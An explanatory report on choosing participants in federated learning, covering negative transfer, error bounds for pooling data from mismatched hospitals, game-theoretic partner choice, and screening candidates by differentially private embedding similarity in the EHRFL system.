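# Choosing participants in federated learning: similarity screening and the harm done by mismatched data

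## What federated learning is and how one participant can harm another

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, which dealt with mobile phones, whose messages and photographs are too private to upload. Patient records are also hard to pool. Verbeke, Wamba Momo and De Moor (2023), in *Client Recruitment for Federated Learning in ICU Length of Stay Prediction*, point out that privacy law in Europe and the United States restricts it and that data-sharing agreements often bring long delays.

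Because the records are kept apart, nobody can look through a partner's data to see whether they suit the purpose, and unsuitable data can make the model worse. Some federations therefore compare would-be participants before training and leave out the least similar. In such a federation, the host is the organisation that wants the model for its own use, a candidate is an organisation it might admit, and the target distribution is the kind of data the finished model will be used on.

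### One round with three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts death in intensive care. Hospitals A and B each have 2,000 patient records, and C has 6,000. For simplicity, suppose the model has a single adjustable number, the weight it gives to one blood test, which starts at 0.40. One round of federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method, runs as follows.

1. The server picks the clients for the round, here all three, and sends each of them the current weight, 0.40.
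2. Each hospital trains on its own records, going through them a few times and adjusting the weight to reduce the errors. A ends at 0.60, B at 0.50 and C at 0.10.
3. The hospitals send these three numbers to the server.
4. The server averages them in proportion to each hospital's share of the records: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.28.
5. The shared weight is now 0.28, and the next round starts from there.

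A real model has thousands or millions of such numbers, and the server averages them all this way in each round. Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. When two models started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When two models started from the same weights and each trained on a different 600 images, their average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all participants the same model. However, both sets of images in this experiment came from the same source, unlike the records of different hospitals.

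Training on A's records raised the weight from 0.40 to 0.60, but the round as a whole lowered it from 0.40 to 0.28. Without C, the average would have been 0.55. C has done nothing wrong, and its value of 0.10 may be exactly right for its own patients, but it holds 60% of the records, so its value counts for 60% of the average. Whether A is worse off depends on how much of the 0.60 reflects A's patients in general and how much is chance variation in its 2,000 records. Error bounds, the subject of the next section, are an attempt to measure both on the same scale.

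### Few organisations or many devices, and whose model it is

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish "cross-silo" federations of organisations, typically with 2 to 100 clients, from "cross-device" federations of phones and other devices, with up to ten billion. A phone takes part when it is idle and charging, may drop out halfway, and will probably join the training of a given model only once. A hospital is nearly always available and the server can identify it, so a host can examine each candidate and decide whether to admit it. An organisation may also need the federation less than a phone does, since a phone rarely holds enough data to train a competitive model alone. Mueller and Street (2026), in *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, observe that an organisation may have enough data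 for its own model to compete with the collaborative one.

The other distinction concerns whom the model is for. FedAvg looks for the weights *w* that minimise

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(w),

where Fₖ(w) is the average error on client k's records, nₖ is the number of those records and n is the total. This is a sensible goal if the model is meant for everyone, and under it C deserves the largest say, because C has the most patients. A host has a different goal: the lowest error on its own target distribution. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, argue that most of the research on federated learning assumes away the gap between the two, either by taking the clients' combined data to represent the target or by supposing that every client helps. If A is the host, C's 6,000 records are worth only as much as they improve predictions for A's patients.

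### Three ways in which hospitals' data differ

Here x is the model's input data about a patient, and y is the outcome it must predict. Avent and colleagues classify differences between clients by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes. Three of their categories matter most for this report.

Label shift is a difference in P(y), the frequency of each outcome. In the intensive-care records that Mueller and Street used, from 50 American hospitals, the share of stays that ended in death ranged from 6% to 23%. This difference matters even if dying patients look the same everywhere. If a finding is four times as common among patients who die as among those who survive, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that finding has a risk of death of about 20% in the hospital where 6% die and about 54% in the hospital where 23% die. A model that predicts a risk between these two will be too high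 for the first hospital and too low for the second, though it can still rank each hospital's patients in the right order.

Feature shift is a difference in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, one hospital unit may treat mostly elderly patients and another mostly young accident victims, but patients of the same age with the same findings face the same risk in both. A single model can in principle serve both units, but a model of limited size trained mainly on accident victims may fit elderly patients less closely than it could have.

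Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), differs between participants. Suppose two hospitals admit identical patients, but one moves dying patients to a hospice and records them as discharged alive. Patients with the same measurements can then have different recorded outcomes. No single model can be right for both hospitals unless it can distinguish them, and comparing only their inputs would show no difference.

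Real hospitals probably differ in all these ways at once, and in how much data they hold. Most experiments with artificial clients have simulated only label shift, because researchers can easily produce it by dividing an existing dataset by outcome.

### Two meanings of harm

The term negative transfer comes from research on transfer learning, which uses data from one task or source to help with another. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, use it for the case in which the borrowed data reduce performance on the target. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made this exact. Let L be a learning algorithm, T the target data, S the data from elsewhere and R the expected error on the target distribution. Negative transfer occurs when

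R(L(S, T)) > R(L(∅, T)),

that is, when the same algorithm does worse with S than without it. The algorithm has to be the same on both sides, or the difference may come from the method and have nothing to do with the data. The definition also makes harm relative to what the target data can achieve alone. A host with almost no labelled records can hardly suffer negative transfer, since its own model would be little better than guessing. A host with plenty of them can lose by learning from a source that is only slightly different.

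In a federation, "without S" can mean two things, and studies often mix them. In the local-only comparison, S is everybody else's data, so the host compares the federated model with the one it could have trained alone. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the Collaboration Structure in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, and Mueller and Street use this meaning. In the leave-one-out comparison, S is one client's data, and everything else, including the other clients, stays the same. A host can use the local-only comparison to decide whether to join, but it needs the leave-one-out comparison to decide whom to admit.

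Some invented scores for hospital A show how far apart the answers can be. The scores are AUROC values, which measure how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

| Clients in training | AUROC on A's patients |
|---|---|
| A alone (local-only model) | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.83 |
| A and B, without C | 0.85 |
| A and C, without B | 0.79 |

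For A, the federation of three beats the local-only model by 0.03. But including C makes A's result 0.02 worse, and the gain from B hides this loss. A study that reported only the first two rows would find no negative transfer.

The result of a leave-one-out comparison depends on who else is in the group. If another client had patients nearly identical to B's, removing either one would change little, and both would look dispensable. Each client tested also requires another full training run, and removing clients one at a time may not find the best group. A host with 19 candidates has 2¹⁹ possible groups, more than half a million. Xie and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating each client's contribution during training, on a small sample of target data. This differs from retraining without the client, because the client's earlier updates remain in the model.

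Most published figures compare federated training with local-only training, and averaging over clients obscures even that comparison. In *LINDT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) define "negative federated learning" for a whole system, using a weighted sum of the clients' gains over their private models. Suppose the weights follow data size, with C holding 60% of the data and A 20%. If C gains 2 points, B gains nothing and A loses 5, the sum is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +0.2, and the system counts as healthy. The pattern also appears in real results. In *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, Kabgere and SS (2026) measure harm to each client as its local-only accuracy minus its federated accuracy. Their clients held networks, such as papers linked by citations, and one client whose network had an unusual structure lost more than half its achievable accuracy by joining.

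Mueller and Street tested a method called FML, in which each hospital's own model and a shared one learn from each other's predictions. Across 50 hospitals, it raised the mean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on deaths and the accuracy on survivals) from 66.2 to 68.1. But 32% of the hospitals scored more than half a point lower than they did with a model trained only on their own data. Some of this apparent harm is probably chance, because the smallest hospitals had about 300 stays, of which 15% served as the test set. That is perhaps 45 patients and at most about ten deaths, so predicting one death differently would move the hospital's score by about five points, ten times the half-point margin. Even so, a rise in the mean is weak evidence that any one hospital benefited.

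### Selecting clients: for what purpose, and when

Two well-known remedies for mismatched data don't change who participates. FedProx, introduced by Li, Sahu and colleagues in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018), adds a penalty, (μ/2)‖w − wᵗ‖², to each client's training loss. The penalty grows as the client's weights w move away from the shared weights wᵗ at the start of the round. Personalised methods give each client its own model, for instance by keeping some layers local or by training a separate model with a penalty for differing from the shared one.

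Neither FedProx nor personalisation decides which clients to admit. Under FedProx, hospital C might stop at 0.25 instead of 0.10, but it would still make up six tenths of the average. With a personalised model, A could undo some of the harm, but its model would still depend on a shared model that C had influenced. Bao and colleagues note that many personalised methods suffer from negative transfer for this reason. A few methods weight each of the other clients' models separately, which is close to choosing participants, but they can do this only after those clients have trained and shared their models.

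Choosing participants is called client selection, and it can serve largely unrelated aims. Often the aim is speed. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, describe FedCS, a method in which each client estimates how long its next round will take and those above a threshold are dropped. Other methods aim to save communication or energy, exclude saboteurs, or include clients with rare but valuable data. Verbeke and colleagues want to reduce the resources that training needs and to have representative clients, so they prefer hospitals with many records and a spread of outcomes close to that of all the hospitals together. Xie and colleagues select clients for relevance to one host's target, which can reverse the choice. In the example, C supplies 60% of the records and so dominates the population. A rule that selected representative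 clients would keep C and might well drop A, the host.

A selection rule can even make clients with mismatched data more likely to be chosen. Power-of-Choice, a widely cited method, favours clients on whose data the current model makes large errors, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. *VARS-FL* (2026) points out that the errors may be large because the client's data come from a different distribution.

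Methods for choosing participants also differ in when they make the choice. The original form of FedAvg draws a random fraction of the clients in every round, purely for efficiency, and most selection methods replace that draw with a better-informed choice. Verbeke and colleagues reserve the word recruitment for a choice made once, before the federation exists. Per-round methods have better evidence because they can measure the effect of a client's updates, but they need every candidate to join and train at least once. This is a minor burden for a phone, but for a hospital it can mean contracts, software and months of preparing records before anyone knows whether its data are useful. Recruitment avoids this burden but has to rely on what a candidate can disclose beforehand. It also fixes the choice before training, although Xie and colleagues observed that clients' contributions vary considerably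 from round to round. Similarity screening is a form of recruitment that selects for relevance to the host by scoring each candidate once, before training, on how close its data are to the host's.

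## When theory says another client's data will help or harm

Another client's records reduce the influence of chance on a host's model, because the model learns from more patients, but they also pull it towards patients who may differ from the host's own. Nobody can calculate both effects exactly for most models, but a few lines of algebra are enough when the model estimates a single average.

### Estimating one average

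Suppose a host wants to know the average of some blood value among its patients. It has n₀ records, and individual values vary around the average with variance s². If the host uses only its own records, its expected squared error is s²/n₀. A client offers n₁ more records with the same variance, but the average among its patients is off by b. Pooling all the records has two consequences:

- The variance of the estimate falls to s²/(n₀ + n₁).
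- The estimate acquires a bias of b·n₁/(n₀ + n₁), because the client's records make up that share of the total.

The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so pooling helps when

s²/(n₀ + n₁) + b²n₁²/(n₀ + n₁)² < s²/n₀.

Subtracting s²/(n₀ + n₁) from both sides leaves s²n₁/(n₀(n₀ + n₁)) on the right. Multiplying both sides by (n₀ + n₁)²/n₁² then gives

b² < s²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

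With s = 1 and a client with 900 records, a host with 100 records can tolerate a gap of up to about 0.105. A host with 1,000 records can tolerate only 0.046. A client with a gap of 0.08 falls between the two:

| Host's own records | Squared error alone | Squared error with the client's 900 records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0062 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |

The same client cuts the small host's error by 38% but nearly doubles the large host's, so hosts with plenty of data should be more selective. More records from the client would not change this, because even with an unlimited number, the tolerated gap is s/√n₀, or 0.1 for the small host.

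The decision is hard in practice because the host does not know b and has to estimate it from the difference between its own average and the client's. The variance of that difference is s²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), which is exactly the limit on b². A gap at the break-even point is therefore only one standard error wide, and an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect it about one time in six.

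So far the client's influence has depended only on its size, as in FedAvg. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, let the host choose the weight α that it gives to the client's average. If e₀ is the expected squared error of the host's own average and e₁ that of the client's average, both measured against the host's true value, the best weight is

α* = e₀/(e₀ + e₁).

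The best weight, α*, lowers the error by a fraction α*, and any positive weight below 2α* beats working alone. Substituting FedAvg's weight, n₁/(n₀ + n₁), into this rule gives the condition on b² again. Because α* is above zero unless the host's own average is free of chance error, a small enough weight helps however unsuitable the client is. For the host with 1,000 records and the client with a gap of 0.08, the best weight is about 0.12, which would lower the error by 12%. FedAvg's weight of 0.47 is more than twice that, so it would do worse than working alone.

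Excluding a client can still make sense, because α* depends on the unknown gap and too much weight can raise the error far more than the best weight lowers it. In one example from Grimberg and colleagues, the host and the client have 100 records each and their averages differ by half a standard deviation. The best weight for the client is 4%, which lowers the error by 4% compared with using the host's data alone. A weight of 20% raises the error by 68%, and equal weights multiply it by 6.75. A host that is unsure of the gap loses very little by leaving such a client out.

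Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, found a similar threshold for models whose loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single minimum), a wide class that excludes neural networks. If the mean squared distance between the clients' ideal models and their average is below about one over the number of records per client, no method can guarantee substantially lower error than FedAvg. Above that level, none can guarantee substantially lower error than local training.

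The word "substantially" matters because the theorem ignores constant factors, such as a halving of errors, which a hospital would care about. The theorem also describes the group as a whole, so it doesn't show which client to drop. To choose between the two methods without knowing the distances, Chen and colleagues suggest running both and keeping the model with the lower test error.

### A bound for classifiers

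Bao and colleagues address the choice of partners for classifiers, including neural networks. No exact error formula exists for these, so their method, FedCollab, relies on an upper bound. Let client i be the host, and let it train with a coalition of other clients. Theorem 3.3 states that

εᵢ(ĥ) ≤ εᵢ(hᵢ*) + 2φ + 2 Σⱼ αᵢⱼ D(i, j),

where the sum runs over the other clients. The symbols have the following meanings.

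- εᵢ(ĥ) is the trained model's error rate on the host's target distribution.
- εᵢ(hᵢ*) is the lowest error rate that any model of the chosen type could reach there. The choice of partners does not affect it.
- φ is an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the coalition's data grow. With FedAvg's weights and M records in the coalition, φ = K/√M.
- αᵢⱼ is the weight of client j in training.
- D(i, j) is the distance between the two clients' data. To find it, one would take every model of the chosen type, compare its error rates at the two clients, and keep the largest difference. It lies between 0 and 1.

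The constant K reflects how flexible the model is:

K = √(2d log(2m + 2) + log(4/δ)).

Here m is the total number of records across all clients, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models of this type can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier, d is the number of inputs plus one.

Each new partner lowers the allowance for chance and adds to the sum of distances. This is the same trade-off as in the estimation of an average. Corollary 3.4 covers the two extremes. If all distances are zero, the bound is lowest when everyone trains together with FedAvg's weights. If even the nearest client is beyond a certain threshold, the bound is lowest when the host trains alone. Corollary 3.5 applies the same threshold to single clients: the coalition with the lowest bound for the host contains nobody at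 a distance greater than

D_thr = K√m / (2mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of records the host has.

A linear classifier with nine inputs has d = 10. If the clients hold 10,000 records in total, the host holds 1,000, and δ = 0.05, then 2d log(2m + 2) is about 198.1 and log(4/δ) is about 4.4, so K = √202.5 ≈ 14.2. The threshold is 14.2 × 100 / 2,000 ≈ 0.71.

The three hospitals in the earlier example also held 10,000 records in total, with 2,000 each at hospitals A and B and 6,000 at hospital C. With the same classifier, the threshold is 0.36 for A and B and 0.12 for C. If the distance between A and C were 0.2, A's threshold would not rule out C, but C's would rule out A.

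A client within the threshold can still be a poor partner. In the earlier example, the host has 1,000 records. If the other 9,000 all come from clients at the same distance D, the bound on the host's error is 0.90 above the lowest achievable error when it trains alone and 0.28 + 1.8D above it when it trains with everyone. Training together lowers the bound only if D is below about 0.34. Clients between 0.34 and 0.71 pass the test in Corollary 3.5, yet adding them all raises the bound. The bound is also loose, because 0.90 is close to 1, the highest possible error rate.

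For larger models, the threshold exceeds 1, the greatest possible distance, so the corollary cannot exclude any client. In this example, the threshold passes 1 at d = 20, the VC dimension of a linear classifier with 19 inputs, and reaches about 7 at d = 1,000. Neural networks can have a far higher VC dimension than that.

Bao and colleagues therefore tune K rather than calculate it, trying the values 6, 8 and 10 and reporting the best result. At K = 0 every client trains alone, and as K grows the method eventually puts all clients in one federation. The theorem gives the form of the trade-off between quantity and distance, but the tuned constant determines how selective a host should be.

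### Why a large distance does not prove harm

An upper bound limits how bad the error can be. If the bound rises when a client joins, the error itself may still fall.

The distance makes this likely, because it depends on the worst case over all models, including ones nobody would train. Suppose 80% of the patients at one hospital are elderly, and 10% at another. A model that is wrong about every elderly patient and right about everyone else has an error rate of 0.80 at the first hospital and 0.10 at the second. If the chosen model type includes such a model, the distance is at least 0.70. Yet a single rule may be right for all patients at both hospitals, and records from either would help find it.

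In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) make a similar objection to bounds that contain a distance term. Such a term stays the same however many records the clients collect, while a host training alone would get ever closer to the lowest achievable error. They instead use the transfer exponent ρ. Ignoring constant factors, n records from a source with exponent ρ are worth n^(1/ρ) of the host's own. At ρ = 2, 10,000 outside records are worth about 100 of the host's own. The exponent can also be below 1, which makes outside records worth more than the host's own. This can happen when the source has many examples of a difficult kind of case that the host rarely sees.

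The transfer exponent can also differ by direction. A general hospital may treat many patients like those of a specialist clinic, while the clinic sees few of the hospital's other patients. The hospital's data are then more useful to the clinic than the clinic's are to the hospital. A symmetric distance, such as the one in FedCollab, gives both directions the same score.

### Why pairwise distances do not identify the best group

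Errors from different clients can also cancel. Suppose the host with 1,000 records is again estimating an average with s = 1, and two clients have 900 records each. One client's average is 0.2 too high and the other's is 0.2 too low. Adding either client alone makes the host's squared error 9.5 times as large, but adding both removes the bias and makes the squared error 64% lower than the host's own. Screening the clients separately would reject both. The FedCollab bound would count both distances in full because its proof adds their absolute sizes.

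In *SP-CACW*, Kiselman and Levy (2026) account for this with a method for a single target client. In each training step, every client computes a gradient, the direction in which its own data would move the model. A client's bias is the difference between its gradient and the target client's. Biases are vectors, and the target's error depends on the length of their weighted sum, so opposite biases cancel.

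To get a simple formula for the weights, Kiselman and Levy replace that length with a looser bound, which adds up the squared lengths of the separate biases. The resulting screening rule gives zero weight to clients whose bias exceeds a cut-off. It gives the others more weight the smaller their bias and the less noisy their gradients. The cut-off comes from an approximation that ignores how biases can cancel each other out. Kiselman and Levy warn that similarity alone is "an insufficient proxy for peer quality", since a slightly different client with little noise can be more useful than a very similar client with a lot of noise.

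How much a host can expect clients' biases to cancel out depends on why the clients differ. Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Crowd the Right Question*, analyse a favourable case in which all clients observe the same truth, with distortions that are independent and zero on average. The best weights are then inversely proportional to each client's expected squared bias and never reach zero. Weights proportional to dataset size can be arbitrarily bad, because a client's dataset size may be unrelated to its bias.

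In their example, 20 clients each have an expected squared bias of 1 and one client has 100. Equal weights give a combined squared bias of 0.272, which is worse than four good clients would give on their own. The best weights reduce it to just under 0.050. Dropping the bad client and weighting the rest equally gives 0.050, so excluding a client this extreme works almost as well as using the best weights.

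A host cannot assume that the distortions average out. If all the other hospitals send dying patients to hospices and the host does not, their data will all differ from the host's in the same direction. Kuruzov and colleagues prove that comparing clients with one another cannot reveal a distortion they all share. A host with its own target can look for such a distortion by testing the model on records it kept out of training.

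### Whether a host can find good partners from the data

Most of these rules require the host to know how far each client's data is from its own. *Sample Optimality and All-for-all Strategies in Personalized Federated and Collaborative Learning* (Even, Massoulié and Scaman, 2022) derives the minimum number of samples that a group needs to train a good model for one member. Its strategies reach that minimum, but they require knowing the distances between the clients' data in advance.

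Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that no algorithm can always find the good sources by comparing the datasets, even when the same classifier is best for every source. Their proof covered only small datasets, which left open whether more records per source would solve the problem. Hanneke and Xu (2026) proved in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that the result holds for datasets of any size. They conclude that a better method needs outside information, such as which sources are most relevant to the target.

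Both proofs require the number of sources to grow exponentially with the number of records in each, so that a few informative sources are lost among a huge number of nearly uninformative ones. With 1,000 records per source, that would take far more hospitals than exist. The proofs therefore do not rule out a reliable method for 20 hospitals, although a host with few records would still have trouble detecting small gaps.

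A positive result from Hanneke and Kpotufe is more relevant to screening. If the host knows only how the sources rank in usefulness for its target, a simple procedure comes close to the best possible error rate. The procedure relies on pooling the top few sources, so the host mainly has to decide how many to include. With 19 candidates, it has 20 groups to consider, counting the host alone, instead of more than half a million. The best group may leave out some sources even though the same classifier is best for all of them.

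This result gives good theoretical support for screening, because a similarity score supplies an order. But the order has to reflect usefulness to the target, which may differ from similarity. The result also assumes that one classifier is best everywhere, which is usually false under concept shift.

*Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) also challenges the idea of a fixed cut-off. It gives a client zero weight whenever the client's gradient differs from the host's by more than the length of the host's own gradient. For example, when the task is to estimate an average, a client whose average is 0.5 away from the host's is useful only while the current estimate is more than 0.5 from the host's true value. Early in training, even a rough direction helps. The best set of partners therefore shrinks as the model improves, whereas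 a host that screens candidates beforehand chooses only once.

*Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (2025) instead changes the training method, adding a correction for the difference between the group's direction and each client's own goal. If n clients have similar enough goals, chance error falls in proportion to 1/n, as it would with identical data. Once their dissimilarity exceeds 1/n, it limits the gain, and further clients add little. This correction gives a host less reason to exclude anyone, but every client has to take part in the training.

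### When every client chooses its partners

Each candidate has its own target and may refuse to take part, a possibility the calculations so far ignore. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) analyse this situation in *Model-sharing Games*, using exact errors for averages and linear regression. In their model, the clients' true averages are random draws, and no client knows whether its own is unusual.

If all clients have the same number of records, whether they should federate depends on how that number compares with the ratio of the variance within clients to the variance between them. In the paper's example, these variances are 10 and 1, so the ratio is 10. Every client does best in one large federation if each has fewer than 10 records, and alone if each has more. This agrees with the condition on b², since the expected squared gap between two clients is twice the between-client variance.

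Clients of different sizes can want different things. Here two clients have 5 records each and one has 25, and the figures are expected squared errors:

| Arrangement | Small client 1 | Small client 2 | Large client |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Small clients together, large client alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Small client 2 with the large client | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
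| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large client would prefer to federate with one small client, but the small clients do better with each other. If all three federate, the large client is worse off than alone and leaves. An arrangement is stable if no group of clients would all gain by breaking away, and the only stable one here is for the small clients to federate without the large one. In this example it also has the lowest total error, but stable arrangements don't always. Donahue and Kleinberg's follow-up, *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021), studies how much more error a stable arrangement can have than the best one.

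The conflict disappears if each client can choose its own weights for combining the others' models. Donahue and Kleinberg show that a federation of all clients is then best for every client, because a client can always give another a weight of zero. The gains are very uneven, however. With three clients of 30 records and one of 300, the small clients' errors fall by 19% and the large client's by about 2%. The model leaves out the costs of taking part, which for a large hospital could easily outweigh a 2% gain.

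*Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes how such refusals can spread. Suppose all clients draw on the same population, and each one's dataset contains all the records of the next smaller one. The largest client has nothing to gain, so it leaves. The second largest could have learned only from the largest, so it leaves too, and eventually everyone trains alone, even though their data match perfectly.

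The method has three steps and looks for a collaboration equilibrium, a division of clients into coalitions that no group of them would jointly abandon for a better one.

1. For each client, find the smallest set of partners that gives it the best possible model. These links form a "benefit graph".
2. Look for a coalition whose members all get their best possible model within it, and which no smaller group could leave without loss to one of its members.
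3. Set that coalition aside, and let the remaining clients choose again among themselves.

Cui and colleagues applied this to predicting deaths in ten American hospitals, five with about 1,000 patient samples each and five with about 100. In the equilibrium, the hospitals formed a pair and a group of seven, with one small hospital on its own. That hospital reached an AUROC of 0.83 when it could learn from all the others, but none of them needed its data, so in the equilibrium it had only its own data to learn from and scored 0.70.

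The figures are weak evidence that the equilibrium is worth finding. Five of the ten hospitals scored higher with ordinary FedAvg than in the equilibrium, and the averages were almost the same, at 0.696 and 0.701. One of those five belonged to the pair, whose members should have had their best possible models. Chance probably explains much of these results, since over 90% of the samples were survivors and the small hospitals must have had only a few deaths to test on.

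The method also shares the main drawback of per-round selection. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that all the clients must train together before anyone can draw the benefit graph, and they propose that a trusted third party, such as an industry association, organise this.

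## How screening by embedding similarity works

Similarity screening lets the host choose partners before any joint training, using a single list of numbers from each candidate. *Client-Centered Federated Learning for Heterogeneous EHRs* describes such a system, EHRFL, for hospitals with electronic health records (EHRs). Kim, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, first posted the paper in April 2024 and have since revised it.

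EHRFL compares hospitals by their patients' embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent one record, here one patient's stay in intensive care. The model makes similar predictions for patients with similar lists.

### From records to embeddings

Hospitals store the same facts in different ways. Even within one Boston hospital, the code for dialysate fluid is 225977 in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and 230085 in its successor, MIMIC-IV. Converting every database to a common format would solve this, but medical experts would have to match each hospital's tables, drugs and procedures to the standard ones.

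Kim and colleagues instead write each event in a patient's record as a line of text with the type of event, then the name and value of each field. Plain descriptions replace any medical codes. For example, a blood-sugar measurement becomes "labevents itemid Glucose value 70 valueuom mg/dL".

Two small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, turn this text into an embedding. The first converts each event into a list of numbers, and the second combines each patient's lists into one embedding. The model uses only events from the first 12 hours of the stay. Separate output layers then use the embedding to predict 12 things, such as death within two weeks, a stay of more than three days, and the level of creatinine (a sign of kidney function). Training minimises the total error on these 12 tasks, so the embedding comes to hold whatever helps with those predictions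 at the hospital that trains the model.

### The procedure

1. The host trains the model on its own records.
2. The host sends the trained weights to every candidate.
3. The host and the candidates run the model on their own patients, which gives each patient i an embedding lᵢ.
4. They shorten ("clip") every embedding longer than a limit C: l̃ᵢ = lᵢ · min(1, C/‖lᵢ‖).
5. Each hospital averages its n clipped embeddings: l̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ l̃ᵢ.
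6. Each candidate adds random noise to every number in its average. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = C √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε).
7. The candidates send their noisy averages to the host.
8. The host scores how similar each one is to its own average.
9. The host excludes the candidates with low scores and starts federated training with the rest.

FedAvg or any other training method can follow.

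Clipping limits how far one patient can move the average. An embedding of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to a maximum length of C = 1 scales it to (0.6, 0.8). Removing one patient from the sum then moves the average by at most C/n, and the noise is proportional to that limit. Replacing one patient with another could move the average by up to 2C/n, so a guarantee that covered replacements would need twice the noise.

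The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published figure. At ε = 1, one patient's presence changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, apart from a small allowance δ. The noise protects only the candidates' patients. The host sends its weights to every candidate, including those it later rejects, and trained weights can leak information about the records used to train them unless the host also adds noise during training.

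The first version had no clipping or noise, which were added later. The hospitals compared individual patients using precision, a measure from research on image generators. Calculating it means drawing a sphere around each patient in one set, just large enough to reach that patient's nearest few neighbours in the same set. Precision is the share of patients in the other set who fall inside at least one sphere. This requires embeddings of individual patients, which are more sensitive than an average. In Kim and colleagues' later tests, comparing averages worked about as well for choosing partners.

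### Three ways to compare two averages

Let h be the host's average and s the candidate's. Kim and colleagues tested three measures.

- Cosine similarity is h·s / (‖h‖ ‖s‖). It is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖h − s‖.
- KL divergence is Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ/Qⱼ), where P and Q are two lists of probabilities. It is 0 when they match.

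KL divergence compares probability distributions, so using it on embeddings takes an extra step. Each hospital applies the softmax function, exp(lⱼ) / Σₖ exp(lₖ), to convert every patient's embedding into positive numbers that sum to 1. It then averages these lists over its patients, and the candidates send this average instead of the average embedding. Unlike the other two measures, KL divergence also depends on the order of the two hospitals in the formula.

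Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank candidates differently. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.2). A candidate at (0.3, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of 1.00 and a distance of 0.32, while a candidate at (0.5, 0.4) has a cosine similarity of 0.94 and a distance of 0.22. Cosine similarity favours the first candidate because it ignores length, while Euclidean distance favours the second. Length can be informative, because an average is short when the patients' embeddings point in many directions and partly cancel. A short average can therefore indicate a varied group of patients. In Kim and colleagues' tests, which had only four candidates per host, the choice of measure made almost no difference.

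### How noise can make a small hospital look different

Kim and colleagues set C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The square root in the formula for σ is then about 4.84, so σ = 4.84/n. The noise on each number is tiny for a large hospital, but it adds up over all the numbers in the embedding. With an illustrative 128 numbers, its total length is about σ√128:

| Patients | Noise per number (σ) | Total length of the noise |
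|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.00024 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.0048 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.55 |

A clipped average has a length of at most 1, so noise of length 0.55 distorts it seriously. Suppose the host's average has length 0.7, and a candidate with 100 patients has exactly the same average before noise. In 128 dimensions, random noise is nearly always close to perpendicular to the average, so the candidate's cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.7/√(0.49 + 0.30) = 0.79. A hospital with 20,000 patients and a true similarity of 0.90 would rank above it. The larger hospital would also rank higher by Euclidean distance, because its distance from the host is 0.31 and the smaller candidate's is 0.55.

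A small hospital's average is uncertain even without added noise, because 100 patients may not be typical of those it usually treats. In this example, however, that sampling error has a length of at most about 0.07. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and privacy noise in proportion to 1/n, so the privacy noise can be larger below roughly 5,900 patients. Kim and colleagues' five clients each had between 20,288 and 45,379 patients, so their results don't show the problem.

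A host that knows the number of patients can correct for much of the noise. On average, the noise adds 128σ² to the squared Euclidean distance, which is 0.30 for the small hospital. After subtracting this, the host would get a squared distance of about 0 for the small hospital, give or take 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the large one, so it would usually rank the small hospital first, correctly. KL divergence is harder to correct. A typical entry in a list of 128 probabilities is 1/128, or 0.008. If a hospital with 100 patients added the same noise to its list, the noise would be six times as large as a typical entry. Many entries would become negative, and their logarithms, which KL divergence requires, would be undefined.

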